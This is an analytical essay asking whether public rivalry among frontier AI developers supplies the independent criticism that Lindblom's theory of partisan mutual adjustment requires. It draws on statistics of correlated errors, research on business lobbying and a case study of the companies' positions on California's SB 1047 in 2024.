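# Whether rivalry among frontier AI developers restores mutual adjustment

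## What partisan mutual adjustment requires of its participants

Partisan mutual adjustment is coordination among parties that pursue their own aims and adapt to one another without a central planner. The term comes from Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), a Yale political scientist. He was a leading theorist of pluralism, the theory that competition among many groups, none dominant, governs democracies and limits power. In his early work, Lindblom argued that bargaining among such groups corrects mistakes that no planner could foresee. From the mid-1970s, he also argued that the position of business in market democracies weakens this correction.

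Both arguments bear on artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, now oppose one another in public. They disagree over regulation, military contracts, China and whether outsiders should be able to download models. Each company has some reason to point out what its rivals get wrong, which a pluralist might welcome. But there are only a handful of these companies, and all of them want to deploy AI. Whether they can supply the criticism Lindblom relied on depends on what his theory requires of participants.

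### How adjustment finds mistakes

In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), Lindblom argued that nobody knows enough to handle a complex problem the way textbooks of the 1950s advised. Officials were supposed to rank society's values, list every policy that might serve them, work out the consequences of each and choose the best. In practice, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and they leave out important consequences, alternatives and values.

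Two years later, Lindblom (1961) used the US federal budget as his worked example in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings to many thousands more. No person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full review would demand, and Congress did not try. Some committees authorised programmes, others appropriated the money, subcommittees looked at segments in isolation, and Congress passed the budget as a series of bills. Lindblom thought that the economists who saw these practices as defects had borrowed their standard from small personal problems and had not shown that the results were worse. Congress had no formal procedure for matching revenue to spending, for instance, but its members generally knew when they were running a deficit. A new procedure would change little unless it also changed their attitudes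 or the pressures on them.

If every decision-maker overlooks something, the correction has to come from other people. Lindblom's *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) is about this kind of correction, and it develops the idea of partisan mutual adjustment at length. Wikisum's *Lindblom*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, summarizes the idea as the claim that people can coordinate without a coordinator, without a dominant common purpose, and without rules that fully prescribe their dealings with one another. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement do this. A "partisan" in this sense need not be selfish. A public health agency is a partisan for health, and it may adjust to others by bargaining with them, persuading them, or working around what they have already decided.

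Urban traffic control, which Lindblom mentioned in the 1959 article, shows the steps. Suppose that a city wants faster buses on a shopping street. It removes the parking from one side during the morning peak and paints a trial bus lane there, rather than redesigning the whole road network. The engineers have compared this plan with two or three similar ones, considering bus times and queues of cars but forgetting deliveries. Within a week, a baker whose flour arrives at eight phones a councillor, and a disability group reports that the lane has removed two reserved bays outside a clinic. The engineers learn something new from each complaint. The city moves the loading bay round the corner and restores the reserved bays. Then the residents round the corner complain about lorries, and the city revises the plan again.

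No one had to settle how many minutes of bus travel are worth one late delivery. The parties only had to accept the revised lane, each for its own reasons. Lindblom made the same point about taxes. One citizen wants a tax cut for its own sake and another as a means to full employment, and they can vote for the same cut without resolving the difference. Agreement on the policy replaces the agreement on values that the textbook method relies on.

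The step also has to be small. A small step limits the damage, makes it easier to tell what caused the damage, and leaves room to go back. *Assessing incrementalism*, a journal article reviewing the theory after half a century, lists reversibility among the theory's five basic assumptions and notes that research on path dependency, the way early choices constrain later ones, has challenged it. If the city had dug a tunnel, the baker's complaint would have come too late. Lindblom expected the defenders of an interest both to get redress after an injury and to head off injuries beforehand. When a decision cannot be reversed, only a warning beforehand can prevent the harm.

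Lindblom called these defenders watchdogs. He argued that a system with enough of them often secures "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than central analysis could. He added that he was not claiming every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog, a qualification he made briefly in 1959 and expanded on in much of his later work.

In a Minnesota talk that Kolderie (1983) wrote up in *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*, Lindblom also argued that people inside a hierarchy gain by distorting what they pass upward, whereas people in a system of mutual adjustment need good information. This is too generous to mutual adjustment. A party to a negotiation needs good information about the others, but it may gain a great deal by hiding what would weaken its own case. The baker will not volunteer that half his deliveries could come at six, so somebody else has to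 know it and have a reason to bring it up.

Lindblom also observed in the 1961 paper that when budget-makers agree, the cause is often a common ideology, prejudice or even "common ignorance when they all miss the same relevant issues". If everyone at the meeting about the bus lane arrives by car or by bus, they may agree on a street that nobody can cross on foot. A shared blind spot is an error that all the parties miss, or keep quiet about for the same reason. Adding more parties of the same kind does not fix it, a problem that research on correlated judgement has since taken up.

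Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that disjointed incrementalism, Lindblom's full strategy of piecemeal decision-making, has almost disappeared as a coherent method, though its separate rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields. *Assessing incrementalism* finds that the theory's premise about the limits of human reasoning has also held up well. It casts more doubt on a premise that matters more here, that the participants in mutual adjustment are distinct and disconnected from one another. Research on policy networks suggests that they are often connected.

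### Why Lindblom came to doubt the correction

Early pluralists knew that some groups had more money than others. According to *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley, 1983), they answered that inequality was "noncumulative", so that a group short of money might have votes, numbers or organisation, and no single asset conferred excessive power. In 1976 Lindblom and Robert Dahl, the other leading pluralist of the period, withdrew part of that answer in a new introduction to their 1953 book *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*. They wrote that they had been wrong to treat business as one interest group among others, because its role in politics is different in kind and much more powerful.

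*Politics and Markets* (1977) explains why governments must accommodate firms. In a market economy, private owners and managers decide where to build, whom to hire and which technology to develop. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to invest. Voters still hold the government responsible for jobs and growth, which depend on private investment, so officials have to offer inducements and avoid measures that would frighten investors away. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

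A July 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books separates this bargaining power from two others that Lindblom described. Companies have wide discretion in the market, since consumers have little say over plant location or the organisation of work. They also spend money on politics, far more than any other source, and on material that promotes free enterprise to the public. This last kind of spending worried Lindblom because it makes democratic control circular. Business helps to form the preferences that voters then express to the government that is supposed to regulate business. Mobil Oil's advertisement in *The New York Times* attacking his argument was itself an example of this spending.

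Because governments depend on investment, firms can influence policy without conspiring and often without lobbying. Lindblom developed the point in "The Market as Prison" (1982). A firm that expects lower returns invests less, unemployment rises, and the government takes the blame, even if the firm never intended a threat. If a supermarket chain joined the baker on the street with the bus lane, a nervous council might drop the lane before the chain said anything, because the chain has three hundred jobs and could open its next store in the neighbouring town, while the baker has a good argument and a vote. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, finds a recent example of business's privileged position in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, where Tesla has a factory.

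Lindblom knew that companies would still fight one another. Importers and domestic manufacturers want different tariffs, and railways and road hauliers want different subsidies. To account for these conflicts, he distinguished grand issues, which concern the basic economic and political order, from ordinary issues, which are all the rest. Grand issues include private enterprise, corporate autonomy and the distribution of wealth. In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), his reply to twenty years of critics, he argued that mutual adjustment on ordinary issues is active, if imperfect, and involves many parties. He thought it was weak or absent on grand issues because business largely agrees on them and mostly keeps them off the agenda.

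Firms may quarrel over ordinary issues while agreeing on grand ones, and an observer who counts quarrels will overestimate how much the system corrects. In AI, which level of government should regulate a model is an ordinary issue. Whether private companies should decide how fast to build systems that may surpass human abilities, and who should own the proceeds, are much closer to grand issues. Frontier developers could disagree bitterly about the regulator without ever challenging one another on these larger questions.

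Lindblom did not conclude that central planning would do better. In the Minnesota talk, six years after *Politics and Markets*, he complained that when people see mutual adjustment fail, they turn to central control instead of repairing the faulty part. By this he meant the rules under which the parties meet, such as those of a legislature or a market. Manley thought this position unstable because Dahl and Lindblom now wanted major structural reform and a redistribution of wealth, yet still defended incremental change and many of the features of the system that, in his view, produced the inequality. His criticism weakens their programme more than it weakens the diagnosis that a sound procedure gives poor results when the parties with most influence over it want the same thing.

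### Vogel's objection

The political scientist David Vogel, in *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), argued that Lindblom exaggerated how much the economy's performance depends on investment decisions and underestimated politicians' ability to influence them. Business people are also not the only ones who need inducements to do their jobs. (Doctors and teachers, one might add, can also withhold their work.) In his notes, Vogel cites a report in *The Economist* that companies with twenty or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that large corporations can get their way by threatening to harm the economy. He accepted that corporations have considerable power but thought ordinary interest-group politics could explain it.

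In the pluralist view, as Vogel's *The new political science of corporate power* (1987) describes it, the power of business rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy, the political skill of particular companies and industries, and the strength of opposing groups. Firms often lose, as when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 over the objections of the car makers. Vogel had himself studied clean-air legislation between 1967 and 1981.

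Later research has given him a good deal of support. Pierson (2015), in *Goodbye to Pluralism?*, reports that scholars have found little evidence that campaign contributions systematically change votes in Congress, and that a large study of lobbying found almost no link between a group's resources and its success. Research on the US Chamber of Commerce found that even a united business community was not especially likely to win on issues that had reached the political agenda.

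Pierson nevertheless thinks that most of his colleagues are mistaken because they have looked for influence in the wrong places, and his argument is the best reply to Vogel. A study of votes in Congress covers only the proposals that came to a vote, and a group with enough power may keep some proposals from getting that far. Pierson draws on critics of pluralism who made this argument in the 1960s and 1970s. One of them, Matthew Crenson, compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana in a 1971 book. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, acted against air pollution more than a decade after East Chicago did, although the company had done little openly to oppose a law.

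Lindblom's claim, as The New York Review of Books put it in 1978, was that business does not always get the concessions it seeks, but that a government cannot displease it radically if the economy is to function. A car maker that loses a fight over exhaust fumes still decides which cars to build and where. Vogel's evidence is therefore strong on ordinary issues and refutes any simple claim that business rules, but it does little to weaken Lindblom's claim about grand issues.

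This reply risks making the theory impossible to disprove, because every victory by business would show its power and every defeat would show only that the issue was ordinary. Researchers can avoid this by deciding which issues are grand before looking at who won, and then looking for proposals that people outside the industry have made and no company has taken up. If a company then departs from the others and supports such a proposal against its own interests, that counts as evidence against Lindblom. If none does, the result is consistent with his view, though the proposal may simply have been a bad one.

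### What a set of rivals must have

Lindblom's early and late writings together imply five conditions that a group of rivals must meet for their disputes to work as he described. They also clarify what an independent critic is. An independent critic is a party whose interests and information differ enough from another's that it is unlikely to miss or hide the same error.

The rivals' interests must differ with respect to the error in question. Competition for customers gives a company a motive to expose a fault that only its competitor's product has. The motive disappears when the company's own product has the same fault, since the exposure would hurt both. Even fierce competitors can therefore be useless to the public as critics of a practice they share.

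Participants also need to know different things from one another. The baker was valuable because he knew when the flour came. Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials who have lived through earlier changes to a policy know things that outsiders do not, so the two may find each other's reasoning puzzling. Companies often know their own products well but their rivals' products only from outside, so a rival may be eager to criticise but have little to say that is not already public. If the companies all use similar methods and tests, they may also overlook the same things.

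Someone who knows of an error and would gain from its correction must be free to point it out. Secrecy agreements can prevent this, and so can dependence on a supplier, an investor or a government customer. A formal prohibition is rarely needed to keep a company quiet, because a company that expects to need an official's goodwill has reason to be careful about what it says.

An objection must then have some effect on the decision. The baker could reach a councillor who wanted his vote. A critic who has no vote, legal right, money or ability to withhold something may be right and still change nothing. Companies usually meet this condition better than anyone else. Pierson cites a calculation by Lee Drutman that in 1998 American corporations and trade associations spent 22 times as much on lobbying as unions and groups such as environmental and consumer organisations, and later 34 times as much.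 Because resources are only weakly linked to results, these ratios measure access more than influence. They do suggest that the parties whose interests differ most from those of business tend to have the least access.

Finally, criticism has to cover the whole agenda. Rivals may satisfy the other four conditions on every ordinary issue and still not raise a grand one, because none of them would gain by it. This is the hardest condition to check, since an issue that no rival raises leaves no record of a dispute between them. It has to be checked by comparing what the companies argue about with what legislators, unions, researchers and their own former employees have asked for.

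## When several rival companies count as independent critics

The more often five rival companies make the same mistakes, the less their criticism of one another works as a check on the industry. If two companies rely on the same flawed safety test, the second company's all-clear adds almost nothing to the first's. Statisticians can measure how much shared mistakes reduce the value of each additional critic.

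### The effective number of judges

Suppose that n judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon. Each estimate contains an error of roughly the same typical size. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel when someone averages the estimates, and the variance of the average (the usual measure of how far it strays) falls to 1/n of a single judge's. Fewer errors cancel if they have a pairwise correlation r, which is 0 when one judge's error gives no clue to another's and 1 when the judges always err together. The variance then falls only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's. The group is as precise as a smaller group of independent judges, and the size of that smaller group is the effective number:

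effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges, and a hundred count as 1.98. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

| Correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
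| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, concluded that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and found the upper limits "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses the formula from a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish and finds that nine AI models acting as judges count as about 2.2 independent ones.

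How closely the judges' opinions correlate depends on the question as well as on the judges. Five AI companies may be close to five independent judges of whether one company's chatbot leaks its users' data, since the other four would benefit from exposing a leak. The same five may count as little more than one independent judge of whether the whole industry releases models too quickly.

### What a shared blind spot does

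Only one of the five companies has to notice a harm and speak up for the public to learn of it. So a group of rivals ought to be very effective at exposing harms, even if each is a mediocre critic.

Suppose each of five hypothetical firms has a 30% chance of failing to point out a certain harm, either because it doesn't notice the harm or because it keeps quiet. If these failures are independent, the chance that all five firms fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

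Now suppose that 0.2 of that 0.3 comes from a shared blind spot, such as a test that none of the firms runs, which makes all of them miss the harm one time in five. The rest of the time, each firm misses it independently with probability 0.125, which keeps its overall rate at 0.3 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). The chance that all five miss the harm is now just over 20%, about eighty times as high as before. Testing the firms one at a time would not reveal this change, because each firm's own miss rate is the same. The errors of any two firms now correlate at about 0.58, so by the formula above the five firms count as 1.5 independent critics.

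Adding five more firms of the same kind would cut the chance that everyone misses the harm to 0.0006% if their errors were independent, but it would stay at 20% if they shared the blind spot. Adding one critic who misses the harm 60% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the firms' blind spot, would lower the chance from 20% to 12%, even though this critic is much worse than the firms. The differences in interests and information that Lindblom requires of participants can therefore matter more than how well informed each participant is.

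### Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the optimistic version of this reasoning in 1785. His jury theorem, as Kaniovski (2008) sets it out in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, assumes that jurors choose between two alternatives by simple majority, vote independently, and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these conditions, a jury with an odd number of members is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

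Kaniovski derives a formula for juries whose votes correlate, assuming that the pairwise correlations capture all the dependence between jurors. By this formula, three independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 78% of the time. If their votes correlate at 0.5, the figure drops to 66%, so a single juror would do better than all three.

A second theorem in the same paper, however, describes a family of cases in which correlation does no damage. The two results are compatible because many different patterns of voting can have the same pairwise correlation but differ in how often a majority errs together. We therefore cannot tell how good a jury is from a single figure for how alike the jurors are, and it helps to know what makes them alike.

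In the classic model, the truth about the case is the only common influence on the jurors' votes. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in courtrooms and on many expert panels, everyone sees the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger panel will reach the wrong conclusion with more confidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are also in tension. AI illustrates this, since many of the people who know most about training very large models work, or used to work, for the companies that train them.

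Other theorems preserve part of Condorcet's conclusion. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a very large group can still reach the right answer under a suitable voting rule, provided that the average covariance between voters (a measure closely related to correlation) becomes small as the group grows. That condition might hold for millions of citizens who each take their opinions from a few acquaintances. The result gives little reassurance about a handful of companies, because the group is small and a new entrant may well copy the methods of those already there.

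### What could make AI developers err together

The most obvious thing frontier developers have in common is that they all earn money, or hope to, by deploying models. None therefore has a commercial reason to publicise a harm common to all such models, and five companies could all notice the harm without any of them reporting it.

Investors and suppliers can have a similar effect. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, listed the large technology companies behind the leading developers of the time. Alphabet owned Google DeepMind and had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Inflection AI, and the chip maker Nvidia had invested in Inflection AI and Cohere. The list is three years old, but any investor with stakes in two rivals gains little from a public quarrel that lowers the value of both. Vipra and Korinek also count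 computing power among the scarce inputs that keep new companies out, and a developer that needs more of it has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever sells it.

Shared methods are more likely to cause honest mistakes. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design that all the leading companies came to use for their language models. If models of this design have a fault that the usual tests do not show, every developer may overlook it. Paying people to speak out would not help, because nobody in the industry would know about the fault. Someone would have to test the models in a different way to find it.

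Staff who move between companies can make the companies' judgements more alike, but they can also make each company a better-informed critic of the others. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people who change employers take their habits of thought with them, including their ideas about which risks deserve attention. They also take knowledge of how their former employer works, which rivals otherwise lack. Vipra and Korinek recommend making it easier for staff to move, as a way to keep the market open to new companies, and this could strengthen both effects.

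Critics outside the industry may also have ties to it. The Brookings Institution published Vipra and Korinek's paper, which discloses that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support the institution. The paper still suggests that governments may need to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities, so critics who share a source of money do not always agree. We cannot get a figure for r from any of these common factors.

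### Whether divisions within business weaken it

According to *Managers United for Corporate Rivalry* (Kaufman, Zacharias and Marcus, 1990), pluralists after the Second World War conceded that concentrated wealth threatened democracy, but thought that corporations could turn wealth into political privilege only if they were highly united. They expected competition to keep corporations divided. Division could weaken an industry politically without any company exposing a mistake, so evidence about the power of business is only indirect evidence about error correction.

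The political scientist Mark Smith tested what happens when business is united. His book *American Business and Political Power* (2000) is the research on the US Chamber of Commerce that Pierson drew on. The Chamber has members in most industries and usually takes a position only when they broadly agree, so Smith used its positions to identify the issues that unite business. He then compared what Congress did about those issues, from the 1950s to the 1990s, with public opinion and election results. United business tended to win when the public was already on its side and lose otherwise. Smith argues that this is because the issues that unite business, such as taxes, pollution and product liability, also attract press coverage and voters' attention.

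When a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a draft, invites written comments and then issues a final version. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence was greater when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

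These findings can be reconciled because they concern different stages of government. A tax bill gets news coverage, and a member of Congress who votes against public opinion may lose votes at the next election. Few voters hear about an agency rule on labelling industrial solvents, and agencies need technical detail that companies are well placed to provide. The Regulatory Review, in *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of ninety Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which an agency must answer for its rule to survive in court.

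*Comments that Count* (2026) finds a similar pattern in letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about corporate governance rules. Public companies mostly sided with management, and the companies that wrote were often those with weaker governance. Their letters were more likely to be cited in the final rules and to lead to changes in line with their requests.

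The companies that fill a file with comments may disagree with one another, so Yackee and Yackee's result does not show that their influence comes from unity. Pagliari and Young (2015) argue in *Capital United?* that business influence in regulation often does depend on unity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, *When the business community unites as a lobbying force*, they report that other industries come to the aid of finance more often than they do for other sectors facing regulation. They think this helps to explain why finance has so much political influence.

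This is harder to reconcile with Smith, who found that business often loses when it is united. The difference may lie in which issues unite business. A proposal has to be quite threatening to bring supermarkets, steelmakers and banks together, and a proposal that threatening tends to have strong public support. Unity could therefore help business on any given issue even if the issues that unite it are unusually hard to win.

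AI developers could gain the kind of allies that finance has. Vipra and Korinek write that the market for large AI models may eventually cover the entire economy. A hospital chain or bank that depends on a developer's models would then have its own reasons to oppose restrictions on those models, so its support for the developer would not be independent.

Agreement may also be more persuasive when it comes from critics of different kinds. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar discusses her finding that US agencies change their rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of unlike organisations. Officials may treat agreement between a union and a manufacturer as better evidence than agreement between two manufacturers. They may also find it safer to please several constituencies at once.

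### What businesses told the European Commission

Research on the European Union's AI Act bears more directly on whether companies in different positions want different rules. The European Commission held a public consultation in 2020, before it drafted the law. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of the responses, 201 of them from companies and business associations. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much various dangers of AI concerned them and how important they considered mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping.

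Businesses were less concerned than the other groups, averaging 3.92, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. They also supported mandatory requirements less strongly, averaging 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. All the groups wanted binding rules, but businesses wanted somewhat looser ones. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

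Tallberg and colleagues also compared technology companies and their associations with the rest of business. The technology group scored about 0.4 points lower on concern, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Its average support for mandatory requirements was 4.06, against 4.22 for the rest of business, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A manufacturer that buys AI and a company that sells it have opposite interests in who pays when the system fails, but the two groups' average support for strict rules was much the same.

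This comparison is limited evidence about frontier developers. The technology group had only 52 members, and its views on the dangers varied more than those of other businesses. With so few responses, the survey could have missed a real difference. It also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Similar averages do not prove that errors correlate, because two groups can have the same average while their members make quite different mistakes. The clear differences were between business and everyone else, which suggests looking for independent critics outside business.

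Tallberg and colleagues measured organisations' preferences, whereas Smith and the Yackees measured the outcomes organisations obtained. Together, the studies suggest that a company's objection is most likely to matter when technical rules are being drafted, because there are few other critics at that stage. If the companies agree with one another then, few people with influence are left to object.

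### Whether a critic's motive matters

Rivals may also criticise each other for bad reasons. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy called raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. Suppose that a new rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million. If the rule drives several start-ups out of the market and the large company earns another $30 million a year from their customers, the large company is $10 million a year better off. Vipra and Korinek warn that established AI developers could use lobbying in this way to keep out new ones.

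In the same year Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, called the politics of such rules "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the same laws because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups never had to meet, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law and the bootleggers had a financial reason to support the politicians who did.

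A company that asks for regulation of its own industry may be right even if it stands to profit, so neither idea justifies dismissing it. A bootlegger's profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking harms families, and Lindblom never required his partisans to be disinterested. The baker's complaint in the bus-lane example was correct, though he made it because he was losing money.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized this reply in 1986. In their model, a decision-maker relies on interested parties for information. The parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them, because the decision-maker can check what they say. Competition between them can lead the decision-maker to the same choice as full information would, if the parties' interests conflict sharply enough that someone who knows an important fact always gains by revealing it. A fact that would hurt every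 informed party equally stays hidden, however strong their rivalry.

A critic's motive matters more when nobody can check the claim. If a company would call its rival's model dangerous whether or not it was, the public learns nothing from the accusation. But a test that others can repeat is useful regardless of who runs it.

A critic may also identify a real problem but propose the wrong remedy. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States backed requiring new power plants to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The requirement would apply even to plants that burned cleaner coal from the West, so they had much less reason to buy it. The pollution was real, but the coal producers' interest helped make the solution more expensive than necessary.

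The details of a proposal often reveal more than its stated purpose. An AI developer that proposes safety tests may choose a threshold that exempts its own models, or require paperwork that only a large legal department can handle. A proposal that would cost the company more than its rivals is harder to explain as an attempt to raise their costs, so it is better evidence of a real problem than the same proposal from a company that stands to gain.

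## California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have given the largest AI developers a legal duty to guard against catastrophes. The developers disagreed about it in public. Several explained their reasons in letters, so readers can check which objections changed the text.

### What the bill would have required

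In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that no known model had yet used that much computing power. The bill also applied to models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

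The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for these harms. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary. It had to run the tests before release and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

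The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained on $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages or order a company to comply.

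### How the companies lined up

Meta and Google objected in June. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained in a five-page letter of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also thought the bill asked too much of companies that, like Meta, release their models for others to download. Alice Friend, Google's head of AI policy, argued that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to the Politico newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Microsoft was officially neutral, though one of its lobbyists told Lovely that it preferred a national law.

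OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, although some secondary tables list the company as a supporter. The letter's subject line ends with the word "OPPOSE". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should make rules on national security and the most advanced models, and that states should deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision". Wiener was nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols, but he did not argue that the protocols themselves were a bad idea.

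On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised support if the Legislature adopted all of the company's proposed amendments. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Five days later Elon Musk, the head of xAI, posted on X that California should probably pass the bill.

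Commercial interest explains some of these positions better than others. Liability for what people did with its models particularly threatened Meta, because it could not shut down copies they had downloaded. Anthropic had already published a safety framework with rules for testing models and responding to risks, and the bill would have made its rivals adopt something similar. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, and they opposed the bill. Google and Anthropic disagreed even though Google had invested in Anthropic. Musk's motives are less clear. The bill would probably have covered xAI's future models, but he was also suing OpenAI and may have welcomed a law that burdened it.

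Investors and start-ups were mostly hostile to the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in AI. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, followed four days later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later asked Newsom to veto the bill.

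Hardly any start-ups could have afforded a $100 million training run, so the bill's direct duties would not have applied to them. But many built their products on models that larger companies released for free. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes their fear that Meta would stop releasing its models to avoid liability. They were defending their supplier, as a bank that relied on a developer's models might. They may have been right that Meta would stop, but they had little reason to ask whether its models were safe.

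### What Anthropic's objections changed

On 15 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments. Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic estimated that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed.

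| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| No enforcement before harm, except over missing or dishonest protocols and imminent threats | Fines only after harm or for an imminent threat, but court orders at any time |
| No Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | No division, but a Board of Frontier Models and some powers for an existing agency |
| The quality of a company's protocol to count in judging whether it took reasonable care | Included |
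| No rule on uniform pricing of computing power and models | No such rule |
| No mention of perjury | A signed statement of compliance instead |
| No identity checks on large customers of cloud companies | Checks kept |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports about a company's protocol, and none for contractors | Broad protection, including contractors |
| Fifteen days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

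On fines, the final bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal. The proposal would have let the state penalise a company for failing to publish a protocol or for lying about it, even if nobody was harmed. Under the final bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to make the company comply, but the large fines applied only if the violation had done damage or created an imminent threat.

Wiener had also changed the bill for people who share models freely. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but wanted a bill that would not harm open-source work. The final version's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled, which dealt with the most obvious problem for anyone who releases a model for download.

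### Whether the amendments improved the bill

Some of Anthropic's criticism drew on experience that legislators did not have. It had spent months writing its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. A state agency with no experience of building such models could easily have turned a poor test into a legal requirement. Anthropic also noticed that one passage might stop outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. The company knew how the rules would work in practice, and it offered these useful corrections because it would have to follow them.

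The loss of early fines is harder to defend. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable if a catastrophe followed, arguing that this would give them a reason to find out what works. But liability cannot undo mass casualties, and it deters a company only up to the value of what the company owns. A developer worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, whether it causes $5 billion of damage or $50 billion. Penalties for carelessness before an accident matter a great deal when the damage could be that large. The final bill kept audits and court orders, which would have helped, but a company that expected only a court order would have had less reason to take expensive precautions before anyone complained.

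Lovely reported that Wiener had been reluctant to give up early enforcement altogether. A researcher at a leading company also told Lovely that colleagues working on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The amendments improved the bill's drafting and gave companies more room to revise their tests, but they also weakened the bill by cutting fines further than was needed to fix the problem Anthropic had identified. The state could have fined companies for having no protocol without dictating what the protocol contained.

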